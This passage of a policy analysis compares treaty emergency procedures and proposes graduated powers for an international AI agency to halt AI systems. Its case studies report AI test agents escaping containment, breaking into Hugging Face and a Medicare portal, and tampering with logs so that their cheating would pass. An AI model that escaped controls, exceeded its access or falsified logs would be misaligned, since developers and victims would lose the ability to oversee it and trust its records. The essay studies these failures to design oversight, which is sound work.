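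Some states wanted the Director-General to complete a formal consultation and technical evaluation before the Council voted. Others objected that some traces of an explosion fade quickly. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that inspectors would look for, has a half-life of about five days. The negotiators agreed to run the consultation alongside the Council's discussion, so the Council may approve an inspection before a slow state has answered.

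Different rules apply once the team is inside:

| Decision | Default if the Council does nothing | Votes needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | No inspection | 30 of 51 |
| Continue after the progress report, due within 25 days | It continues | 26 to stop it |
| Drill for radioactive samples | No drilling | 26 to allow it |
| Extend beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | It ends | 26 to allow it |
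| End early on the team's recommendation | It ends | 34 to keep it going |

The drafters sensibly varied whether the vote comes before or after an action begins. Drilling on another country's land is intrusive and hard to undo, so it needs a vote first. Stopping a team that has already started work could destroy the value of what it has found, so the team can continue unless the governments that want to stop it gather the votes.

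The test-ban treaty's entry threshold of 30 votes out of 51 is high compared with past votes at the IAEA Board in Vienna. It is equivalent to 21 votes on the 35-member Board. The Board's referral of Syria in 2011, with 17 votes, and its finding against Iran in June 2025, with 19, would both have failed at that threshold. Under the treaty, unlike at the Board, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

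Both treaties try to deter abusive inspection requests with penalties after the fact. The chemical weapons Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and can consider making it pay toward the inspection. The test-ban Council could also suspend a state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. Harsher penalties would make more sense in the chemical weapons treaty, where an abusive request can get through more easily.

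### Alarm only: Article 99

Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. The Council's rules of procedure then require its president to call a meeting, but they set no deadline, and the Council does not have to act.

Secretaries-General have rarely used it. Counts differ because they often raise a crisis without citing the article, and some lists include Lebanon in 1989. Three cases show how much the result depends on the Council:

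- **Congo, 1960.** Dag Hammarskjöld asked for an urgent meeting on 13 July, after Belgian troops intervened in the newly independent country. The Council authorized military assistance that night, and the first UN troops arrived within two days.
- **Iran, 1979.** Kurt Waldheim raised the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran on 25 November. On 4 December the Council unanimously called on Iran to release the hostages. Iran held them until January 1981.
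- **Gaza, 2023.** António Guterres invoked the article on 6 December, for the first time since he took office in 2017, and appealed for a humanitarian ceasefire. Two days later 13 members voted for a resolution demanding one, Britain abstained and the United States vetoed it.

On 12 December 2023 the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire in Gaza by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions, but such resolutions do not bind states. The Security Council first demanded an immediate ceasefire on 25 March 2024, 110 days after Guterres's letter, with the United States abstaining. Neither the letter nor the Assembly's vote had a clear effect on the fighting. The letter did get governments to take public positions within two days, which is about as much as this power can achieve when a permanent member objects.

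Guterres also sought a somewhat stronger power. In 2021 he proposed an Emergency Platform for what he called complex global shocks, such as a pandemic or a disaster that disrupts many countries and sectors at once. In a policy brief of March 2023, he asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene it automatically when a shock was large enough. The platform would have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited period, but it could not have given orders.

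Some governments feared that the UN Secretary-General's proposed emergency platform would bypass or duplicate existing bodies. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, asks him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to global shocks, within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. It does not give him the standing authority he had requested to convene the platform. Governments' reluctance to let an official decide alone even when to call a meeting suggests that they saw value in controlling who declares a crisis.

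### One suspicion under three rules

Suppose a government has satellite pictures suggesting that its neighbour makes banned weapons in a fertilizer factory, and that each procedure could cover the case. The government files its request at 08:00 on a Monday, and the Secretary-General sends the Article 99 letter at the same hour. Suppose also that the chemical weapons team lands 24 hours later.

| Rule | Governments' decision | Inspectors | Votes needed to block |
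|---|---|---|---|
| Later veto (chemical weapons) | Veto lapses at hour 12, Monday 20:00 | In the country at hour 24, inside the factory by hour 132, Saturday 20:00 | 31 of 41 against |
| Prior approval (test ban) | Vote by hour 96, Friday 08:00 | In the country by hour 144, Sunday 08:00 | 22 of 51 not voting yes |
| Alarm only (Article 99) | No deadline | None unless the Security Council or the neighbour agrees to them | One permanent member's veto, or 7 of 15 not voting yes |

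The later veto gets inspectors into the country up to five days sooner, but it shortens the neighbour's time to hide things by less than that. Under the chemical weapons rules, the neighbour learns of the request at least 12 hours before the team lands and can then keep the team out of the factory for another 108 hours, about five days in all. Under the test-ban rules, it could have 138 hours' notice before the team lands. The larger advantage is that the chemical weapons inspectors would be watching the factory's exits by Wednesday evening. Moving heavy equipment past them would be difficult, but a worker could still carry out a sample or a hard drive.

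The rules differ more in their results when many governments are undecided. If about 40% of members favour an inspection, a quarter oppose it and the rest abstain, the chemical weapons Council has 10 votes against, far short of the 31 needed to block the inspection, so it goes ahead. The test-ban Council has 20 votes in favour and needs 30 to approve the inspection, so it does not go ahead. In the Security Council, six members vote yes and nine are needed, so the proposal fails even without a veto.

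A later veto is the better rule for a visit that the inspected state can limit through managed access, because a mistaken inspection disrupts that state for a few days, while a missed weapons plant could do far more harm. The case for a later veto is weaker if inspectors could take away valuable secrets or if governments file requests to harass their rivals. Prior approval is easier to defend in those cases, and the test-ban treaty's separate vote on drilling shows that a treaty can require approval for one step without slowing the others.

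None of these rules can physically force a state to admit inspectors. Under the later veto, the neighbour breaks the treaty by Saturday evening if it keeps them out, even though no government has voted for the inspection. Under prior approval, it must admit them only after 30 governments have approved the inspection. After an Article 99 letter, it has no new duty until the Security Council imposes one.

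## Designing an emergency power for an AI agency

No international agency has emergency powers over artificial intelligence (AI). The closest equivalents are the European Union's powers over AI models, a warning channel that the United States and China plan to open, and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

### What exists in late 2026

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision). The European Commission can order measures against these models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

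The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel. Under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act, the panel may send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's highest risk class. The alert must give facts and reasons. At least 31 experts must back it, because the implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* require a simple majority of members.

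The Commission may then take three steps:

1. It can request documents and information by a deadline, stating its legal basis and purpose (the European Commission's *Article 91*).
2. It can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access that extends to the source code (the European Commission's *Article 92*).
3. It can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (the European Commission's *Article 93*).

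*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) puts the maximum fine for refusing the last of these at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Unlike the WHO's Emergency Committee, the panel can raise an alarm without being asked. But the Commission does not have to act on the alarm, and no article sets a deadline for doing so. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not expressly attach this condition to withdrawing a model, so the Commission might be able to take that harsher measure sooner. The measures concern the EU market, and it is unclear whether they would cover a model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory.

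The US-China channel would be faster but much weaker. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026).

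The main use of a US-China channel for AI incidents would be to prevent a misunderstanding. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, the first government could use the channel to say that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will sit at each end. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, identify a more basic problem. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and China has no central AI safety body, so neither government can count on having the information it would need to send.

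The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, warning that the time to write common rules may be short, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). The panel's job is to assess evidence and report on it, which can prepare governments for a crisis but gives the panel no means of obtaining evidence that a company withholds.

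National law offers an agency head little to build on. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contained a binding duty or power to stop anything. Only three provide for stopping a system in operation. The EU's law requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but private parties control it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Vietnamese authorities can require a suspension after a serious incident. Many governments would therefore have no clear legal power to carry out an international order to halt a system.

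### Proposals for emergency response

The most detailed triggers come from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They sort incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that only warrant sharing information or offering help ("alert") and those that need neither ("discard"). Three events escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed yet:

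- A model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it.
- A developer loses control of a system.

This list is modelled on the diseases that a health ministry must always report to the WHO. Other incidents escalate if they are severe and spread across borders. Small incidents with the same cause are counted together.

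The case for acting before harm occurs is strong, because a company may see that someone has stolen its model but can't see what the thief does with it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, generally requires death, injury or property damage before the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident, by which time it may be too late to prevent harm.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents and classified five for escalation, two for an alert and three to be discarded. This shows that people can apply the criteria, but it is weak evidence that the criteria would identify the next emergency, because the team chose the incidents and judged the results itself. Two of the five escalated incidents did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm and qualified only when the team assessed many small harms together.

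Other proposals concern the emergency response. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, argues that authorities may need to be able to shut down a data centre that is running a rogue AI or a large cyberattack. The paper describes this as technically fairly simple as long as the system has not spread beyond data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes a halt triggered by evidence of an acute risk of catastrophic harm, but leaves the early-warning system and the emergency plan as open questions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for emergency intervention and joint response mechanisms, alongside worldwide monitoring of the most advanced models.

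In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Chatham House expects that a crisis could make governments agree to things they now refuse, and recommends drafting treaty texts with "red lines" in advance. It says the texts should be modular, so that governments can pick the parts that fit the crisis, and should rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. It also recommends giving national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, formal crisis mandates and predefined triggers.

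This plan best suits governments' present reluctance. But a crisis may produce a rushed power that outlasts the emergency, as Kreuder-Sonnen found at other organizations, so the drafts would have to include the safeguards from the start.

### Whether the agency should have a strong head

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI that can respond rapidly. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that his company supports a US-led body with China as a member. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, also want an international agency, but partly to keep control away from a handful of companies or powerful states.

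The best argument for giving the agency's head strong emergency powers is that governments are slow to accuse one another, and a council of governments can deadlock while the damage spreads. The IAEA is an odd model for acting quickly, though, because its Director General cannot order anyone to stop an activity and needs a Board vote to demand access from an unwilling state.

A contributor to Just Security doubts that the world can wait for a new agency, and proposes a standing Rapid Response Network of the existing AI safety institutes. The article exaggerates when it says a decade-long ratification process created the IAEA. States approved the Agency's Statute in October 1956, and it was in force by July 1957. But the Agency gained its most useful powers only with the NPT, so the article's point about delay holds for the powers that matter here.

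President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That objection applies to weak international rules as well as strong ones. A more specific objection to a strong agency head is that an official who could stop one company's model could decide which company or country leads the field. Rivals would lobby that official, and intelligence services would have reason to forge evidence.

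Perez identifies at least six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, including the model, its access to online tools, the servers and the power supply. Different firms often control these places. He warns that a single authority over all of them would have to coordinate every stop alone, though splitting the power among several agencies makes coordination even harder.

Speed matters most in the first few hours, and the danger of abuse grows the longer a measure lasts and the more people it affects. One official can therefore have the power to impose a small measure but not to extend it.

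### How AI differs from disease and nuclear material

**Events can unfold in hours.** Suppose that an AI agent escapes its developer's control and the number of copies doubles every six hours (an invented rate). The WHO's Regulations give a government 24 hours to report and allow 48 hours for consultation. In 72 hours, one copy would become 4,096. Deadlines for AI are not much shorter than the WHO's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code for AI companies allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. At the same doubling rate, one copy would become 256 in two days.

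Gomez and colleagues describe slow AI harms with no clear beginning or end as "standing conditions", such as psychological harm to a small share of a chatbot's many users. An emergency power suits these harms badly, because it would either never be triggered or never be lifted. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm instead, much as banks do with fraud losses.

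**Companies hold the evidence.** The records of what an AI system did are mostly on its developer's computers, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer has the least incentive to report them. By contrast, doctors in any country can take a sample from a patient, and nuclear inspectors can find uranium particles on a wall. People outside the company may notice an AI system's effects, as the victims of a hack do, but they may not know which system caused them. The evidence could also be unreliable. In its safety policy, which Perez quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that advanced systems might become good at obscuring evidence about themselves.

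**The state concerned may be a great power.** According to The Next Web, the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so a referral like the IAEA's would produce no action against either of them. Only the government of the country where a data centre is located can reliably force it to close.

**The useful emergency measure may be a binding order to halt an AI model.** Advice works against a disease because millions of people can act on it by washing their hands or postponing a trip. But one company usually runs an AI model, so public advice does little if that company keeps the model running.

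### Why a halt needs tighter checks than advice

Of these differences, the speed of events is a reason to let the agency head act quickly, while the others make a mistake more likely or more harmful.

Governments are free to refuse bad advice from the WHO, but not a binding order to halt an AI model. Such an order affects the hospitals, banks and schools that use the model, including those that have nothing to do with the danger. Much of the evidence for the decision may come from a developer that wants to keep the model running or from a rival that wants it stopped. The agency head may also be tempted to order halts only where governments will obey, which would make the power unfair as well as dangerous.

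An agency head's power to order a halt should therefore be narrower than the WHO Director-General's power to declare an emergency. It should apply only to a closed list of triggers and require the agreement of experts, and any halt should expire early. Most of these checks can come after the halt begins, so they need not delay it. Governments would give up some control over the first few days in exchange for much more control over what follows.

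### Choosing the trigger

Drafters could use several kinds of trigger:

- **Harm that has already happened.** SB 53 counts a catastrophe from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This is hard to dispute but comes late.
- **A list of events**, like the three that Gomez and colleagues escalate at once. Officials can act before anyone is hurt, but a new kind of danger may be missing from the list.
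- **A capability.** A model that could help build a weapon would qualify whether or not anyone had misused it. This suits planning, since a capability can exist for months without an emergency.
- **An open standard**, such as an acute risk of catastrophic harm. It covers surprises but leaves the head to decide what it means, as the definition of a PHEIC does.

An open standard is good enough for an alarm, because a mistaken alarm does limited harm. A halt should require both a listed event and a risk of imminent harm. "Loss of control" would need a practical test. The agency could ask the developer to stop the system and show that it has stopped, and a developer that could not do so within an hour would count as having lost control. Helping with a weapon is harder to define because a model can help just by repeating facts from a textbook, so the list would need a threshold for how much help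 counts.

### Who may raise it, and whom the head must hear

Any company, government or member of the public should be able to report an incident. Perez criticizes AI laws for relying almost entirely on what the regulated firm knows, although a bank or hospital may notice a failure first. But the agency would be overwhelmed if it had to respond fully to every report.

The WHO's rules have the opposite problem, because nobody can make the Director-General convene a committee. One solution would be to let any member state, or a small number of the agency's expert advisers, require the head to issue a written decision within hours. The head could decide to do nothing but would have to give reasons. The EU's threshold of 31 experts is too high for this purpose, though it makes sense for an alert that carries the authority of the whole panel.

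Before acting, the head should consult the developer, who knows what a halt would break, and the government where the system runs. The options range from no consultation to the WHO's 48 hours. A few hours seem right for a halt, counted from the first message, with silence treated as no objection. Neither party should have a veto, but a government that refuses to cooperate can make a halt fail, so persuading it is worth some delay. Unlike in an outbreak, consultation might also alert a capable AI system to the coming halt, so the messages should travel on channels the system cannot read.

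Choosing advisers is harder than at the WHO, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Experts from the accused company or its competitors have a conflict of interest. Excluding them leaves academics, safety institutes and former employees, some of whom may still own shares. The lesson of the WHO's 2009 pandemic response is to publish advisers' names and interests in advance and to keep experts with serious conflicts away from the decision.

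A duty panel of five, drawn from a standing roster and on call day and night, could answer within an hour or two. A larger panel would know more and be harder to pack, but it could not meet that quickly. The WHO's expert committees do not vote on scientific questions, but the duty panel should vote, because deciding whether to stop a system that people rely on partly means deciding which harms to accept.

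### Choosing the interim measure

The mildest binding measure is an order to preserve evidence, such as activity logs and a copy of the model. It places little burden on the company, and it matters because cutting the power can corrupt the logs, as Perez points out. Stronger orders could block one user's account, cut an agent's access to certain tools, or stop the model from answering anyone. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would have developers prepare for a similar range of measures.

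A narrow order spares other users, but an agent that loses one tool may find another. Even a full shutdown may not reach copies on other firms' servers or undo messages and payments already sent. Perez therefore wants the companies involved to agree, before the system goes into use, on a plan for interrupting it. The agency would also need a way to prove that an order was genuine, or criminals could shut down a hospital's software by impersonating the agency head.

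The agency could send an emergency order directly to the company, as the European Commission does in the EU, or to the government of the country where the company operates. The direct route is faster, but most governments would probably accept only the indirect one, which would require every member state to pass a law letting it carry out such orders within hours.

A more radical option is to build the halt into the processors. Perez describes proposals for chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorization. Such a system would not depend on a government's cooperation during the crisis. But whoever controlled the renewals could shut down much of the world's computing, and an administrative error might have the same effect. This much power is hard to justify until an agency has a record of using smaller powers well.

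### Confirmation, expiry and review

After the halt begins, a council of governments could have no role, as with a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), or it could have the power to veto the halt later. Alternatively, the halt could lapse unless the council confirms it. Requiring the council's prior approval is too slow for the first few hours, given that the test-ban treaty allows its council 96 hours to decide on an inspection request.

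Letting the council veto the agency head's decision afterwards suits chemical weapons inspections, which end after 84 hours anyway. A halt to an AI system could last for months, so it should expire unless the council votes to continue it. A divided council could then let a justified halt expire. Requiring only a majority of votes cast, not counting abstentions, would reduce that risk, and the state concerned should not vote. If the halt did expire, the developer or its government could still keep the system off voluntarily.

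The sooner a halt expires, the less evidence the head should need to order it. Suppose that a mistaken halt does users 10 units of harm a day, that a real emergency left alone does 1,000, and that the halt would prevent all of the emergency's harm. A one-day halt is worth ordering if the chance of a real emergency is above 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000), or about 1%. A mistaken 30-day halt does 300 units of harm, so the chance has to be above about 23%. The figures are invented, but a short limit lets the head act on weak evidence and makes governments ask for better evidence before they extend the halt.

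Perez proposes that orders expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for restarting the system and who can certify that those conditions have been met. The time limit must also be firmer than the WHO's limit on temporary recommendations has been in practice.

The AI Kill Switch Act offers a useful timetable for reviewing an emergency order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though the order would stay in force. The government would have to decide within five days, and a federal court could review the order within 60 days. An international agency would need a standing tribunal with similar deadlines, because the IAEA's arbitration sets none.

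Reviewers need published reasons to assess an emergency order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the June order to cut off two of its models gave no specific details of the security concern. Some details may have to stay secret for a while because they could teach others how to misuse a model, but the tribunal should see them at once. The council should appoint the reviewers, who should also examine cases in which the head refused to act.

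Compensating users for a mistaken halt would be fair, but paying them from the agency's own budget might make the head too timid to act. A separate fund paid for by AI companies would be better.

### A graduated set of powers

The United States and China are unlikely to accept the strongest powers soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". They do have one reason to accept a short halt, since each would gain a way to stop a runaway system on the other's soil. As with the IAEA's Additional Protocol, states could accept the powers one at a time, and before any particular system is in dispute. The safety institutes could begin with private warnings, which require the least trust.

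The table combines the precedents and proposals above in a way that no treaty or published proposal does. The time limits and panel votes are untested suggestions. "Panel" means the duty panel of five experts, and "council" means the governing body of member states.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Main check | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments privately | Credible report of a danger that could cross borders | Agency head | The state concerned can add its account | Weekly update until the case closes |
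| Order a company to preserve evidence | Credible report of a listed event | Agency head | Written reasons, appeal to the tribunal | 14 days |
| Raise a public alarm and give non-binding advice | Serious risk to other states | Agency head, after hearing the panel | Publication of the panel's views, including dissent | 30 days, renewable |
| Demand records or access to a model | Available information is inadequate | Agency head, after consulting the company and state | Appeal to the tribunal, which does not delay access | 30 days, renewable |
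| Halt one account, tool or use | Listed event and imminent harm | Agency head, with three of five panel votes | Lapses unless the council confirms it | 72 hours |
| Halt a whole model | Listed event and imminent harm that a narrower halt cannot prevent | Agency head, with four of five panel votes | Lapses unless the council confirms it | 48 hours |
| Extend a halt | Continuing danger, shown with new evidence | Council | Tribunal review and published conditions for restarting | 30 days per vote |

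## Testing the design on AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organizations' computer systems. Two of these break-ins are publicly documented in detail, one at the AI company Hugging Face and one at Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. No international agency had a role in either case, but the dates show what an agency head with the graduated powers suggested for AI could have known and done.

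### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them solve the test problems.

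OpenAI gave these dates in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find signs of unauthorized administrator control over an internal server and take it offline |
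| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy private data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking the attack to its agents, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

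Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI is the public's only source for the alerts before 7 July, but it had little reason to invent them, since they show that its staff let a test continue two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the same report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

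### Four clocks

The table applies four timetables from other agencies to the attack. They are the 12 hours in which governments can veto a chemical weapons inspection, the WHO's 48-hour consultation, the sequence the WHO followed over Ebola in May 2026, and the 51 days the IAEA took to find North Korea in non-compliance in 1993. Each could have started on 5 July if OpenAI had been obliged to report its second alert. Otherwise, each could have started on 16 July, when Hugging Face went public, or on 20 July, when OpenAI found the link.

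| Timetable | Start on 5 July | Start on 16 July | Start on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto lapses after 12 hours | By 6 July | By 17 July | By 21 July |
| Consultation ends after 48 hours | 7 July | 18 July | 22 July |
| Committee meets after two days, recommendations follow after five | 7 and 10 July | 18 and 21 July | 22 and 25 July |
| Finding of non-compliance after 51 days | 25 August | 5 September | 9 September |

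The attack ended on 13 July, so the starting date matters more than the choice of timetable.

On 16 July an agency head would have known only that an unidentified attacker had got into one company's systems. That would not have justified a halt, and nobody knew which system to halt. The 48-hour consultation would have ended on 18 July without the head learning anything more. But the head could have asked every large AI developer to check whether its agents were involved and to keep its logs. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. A direct question might have uncovered the link before 20 July. That would have been too late for Hugging Face, but an earlier stop could have prevented agents from taking control of more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

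From 20 July the head would have known which company and model were involved. With a 12-hour veto, the head could have halted the whole model by 21 July, four days before OpenAI did. The halt suggested for an AI agency, which requires four of five votes from an on-call panel, could have begun on 20 July. But the panel might reasonably have refused, because OpenAI had already stopped the tests and nobody knew of an attack in progress.

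The Ebola sequence would have produced a public alarm on 20 July, a day before OpenAI's statement. The extra day could have helped other organizations, since the agents had also used accounts at other companies. Formal recommendations would have appeared on 25 July, when most of the useful advice would have been out of date.

An order to preserve evidence would probably have been the head's most useful step on 20 July. OpenAI was deleting accounts the agents had created and rebuilding affected systems, which was necessary but can destroy evidence. It preserved some files on its own initiative. The agents had also tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating pass, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full investigation. Under the chemical weapons timetable, an inspection team requested on 20 July and landing 24 hours later might not have got into the site until 25 July.

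The IAEA's timetable would have ended on 9 September, two weeks after OpenAI and the investigators published their reports. By then the head would have known nearly everything, but could have added only a judgement on OpenAI's conduct. The comparison is slightly unfair, because North Korea was resisting and OpenAI cooperated. Even a wait of 16 days, the time between Blix's request and the Board's demand for access, would have lasted until 5 August.

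The head could have prevented the attack only by acting on 5 July, when the case for acting would have been weak. By then, an AI company had found traces of an intruder on one internal server, taken the server offline the same day and applied fixes. No one outside the company had been harmed. If "loss of control" means that a developer cannot stop a system within an hour, OpenAI apparently had not lost control.

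That test is too easy in two ways:

- **It ignores how the agents got out.** A developer can regain control on Sunday and lose it again on Wednesday, as OpenAI did. The list of events should include a system that has got past the controls meant to contain it, even if the developer has since stopped it.
- **It relies on the developer's own list of what is running.** OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 29 July they found and shut down another version. Someone would have to check the list.

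A short halt would have helped little without a condition for restarting. If the head had stopped the tests on 5 July for 72 hours, the suggested limit for halting a single use of a system, they would have resumed on 8 July instead of 7 July. The agents found their new route within a day or so of the restart, so the attack would probably have come only a little later. A better order would have kept the tests stopped until someone outside the company confirmed that the agents could no longer reach the internet. To keep the agency from stalling, the order could have let the company restart the tests if no outside checker arrived within 72 hours.

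A demand for records could also have helped. OpenAI's responders connected the suspicious activity to the agents' message board on 27 June, but on 5 and 6 July the incident response leaders did not grasp its importance. Writing a report for an outside body might have made someone put the two findings together, though a rushed report could also have left out the message board.

### The Medicare breach

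Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the second incident from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. It emailed the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) uses the American date, 18 June, which makes the delay look like 84 days.

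The delay had two parts, and another followed inside the government:

1. **54 days to find it.** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It was going back over billions of past test and training runs, a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face.
2. **29 days to report it.** OpenAI then waited until 10 September to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
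3. **Nine days to pass it on.** The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator heard about it only nine days after it arrived.

An agency head with every power in the suggested set could not have acted during the first 83 days, because nobody had told the agency what had happened. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and went public three days after the attack ended, but Services Australia started investigating only when its staff read OpenAI's email. An agency that depends on victims to report would miss break-ins that victims do not notice, which may be the ones that most need its attention.

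A duty to notify would have prevented the 29-day delay. The deadline should run from the first internal record of the incident, because the WHO's experience suggests that starting it after an assessment encourages slow assessments. Under a 24-hour deadline running from 12 August, Australia would have known by 13 August. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information", which answers the usual objection that early reports are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government within days, but this is untested, since he also said Anthropic had found no such access to Australian government sites.

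A duty to notify cannot shorten the 54 days, because a company cannot report what it has not found. To find incidents sooner, developers would have to record what their agents do and review the records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, and that it had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. An agency could read dozens of reports, so a duty to report escapes from containment and unauthorized access to outside systems need not overwhelm it.

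Punishment complicates both duties. If a report leads straight to a fine, a company has a reason not to look for incidents, much as a health ministry that fears lost trade has a reason not to test. The Australian parliament's AI committee proposed a compromise in its final report. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, regulators could not use information from a compulsory report to impose penalties, but they could investigate independently and punish what they found. This seems right for an international agency too, provided the protection covers only companies that report on time.

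The nine-day delay would be the easiest problem to fix. Every government would need a contact point staffed day and night, like the national offices that receive WHO messages. An agency could pass a company's report to that office, so a security team in California would not have to work out whom to contact in Canberra.

Governments have started to respond, but only with domestic measures. On 10 November the Australian government announced that frontier AI companies operating in the country would have to report incidents promptly. *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian policy institute ASPI, says draft laws should follow in early 2027. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the law, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop unsafe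 systems. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* adds that the committee wants near misses reported, which would cover OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July. None of these measures would oblige a company to warn a country where it does no business.

### Five ways the power could fail

Even if reports arrive promptly, the agency head or the people around them could fail. Each failure below is paired with a sign that outsiders could see and a rule that would expose it.

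| Failure | Visible sign | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A silent head | A credible report has arrived, but no written decision follows | Any member state, or two of the agency's expert advisers, can demand a decision with reasons within 12 hours |
| A false alarm | Official accounts conflict, or nobody independent has seen the evidence | The duty panel and tribunal receive the full evidence within a day, and the alarm lapses after 30 days unless renewed |
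| A captured committee | The company under review chooses the reviewers, the period or the documents | The council appoints the reviewers, who set their own scope and publish their interests |
| An emergency that never ends | Each renewal repeats the old reasons | Every extension needs new evidence and a vote, and the company may restart if the vote fails |
| A state that refuses | The deadline passes with offers of talks but no access or proof of a halt | The agency publishes the refusal automatically, and the council votes without that state |

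An agency head who stays silent may look prudent at the time. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the test could continue, and a head who received their report might well have agreed. Member states can use their right to demand a decision only if they know a report has come in, so the agency would have to tell them privately, giving the report's date and type. The rule cannot stop a head from giving bad reasons, but reviewers can later compare the written reasons with what the head knew.

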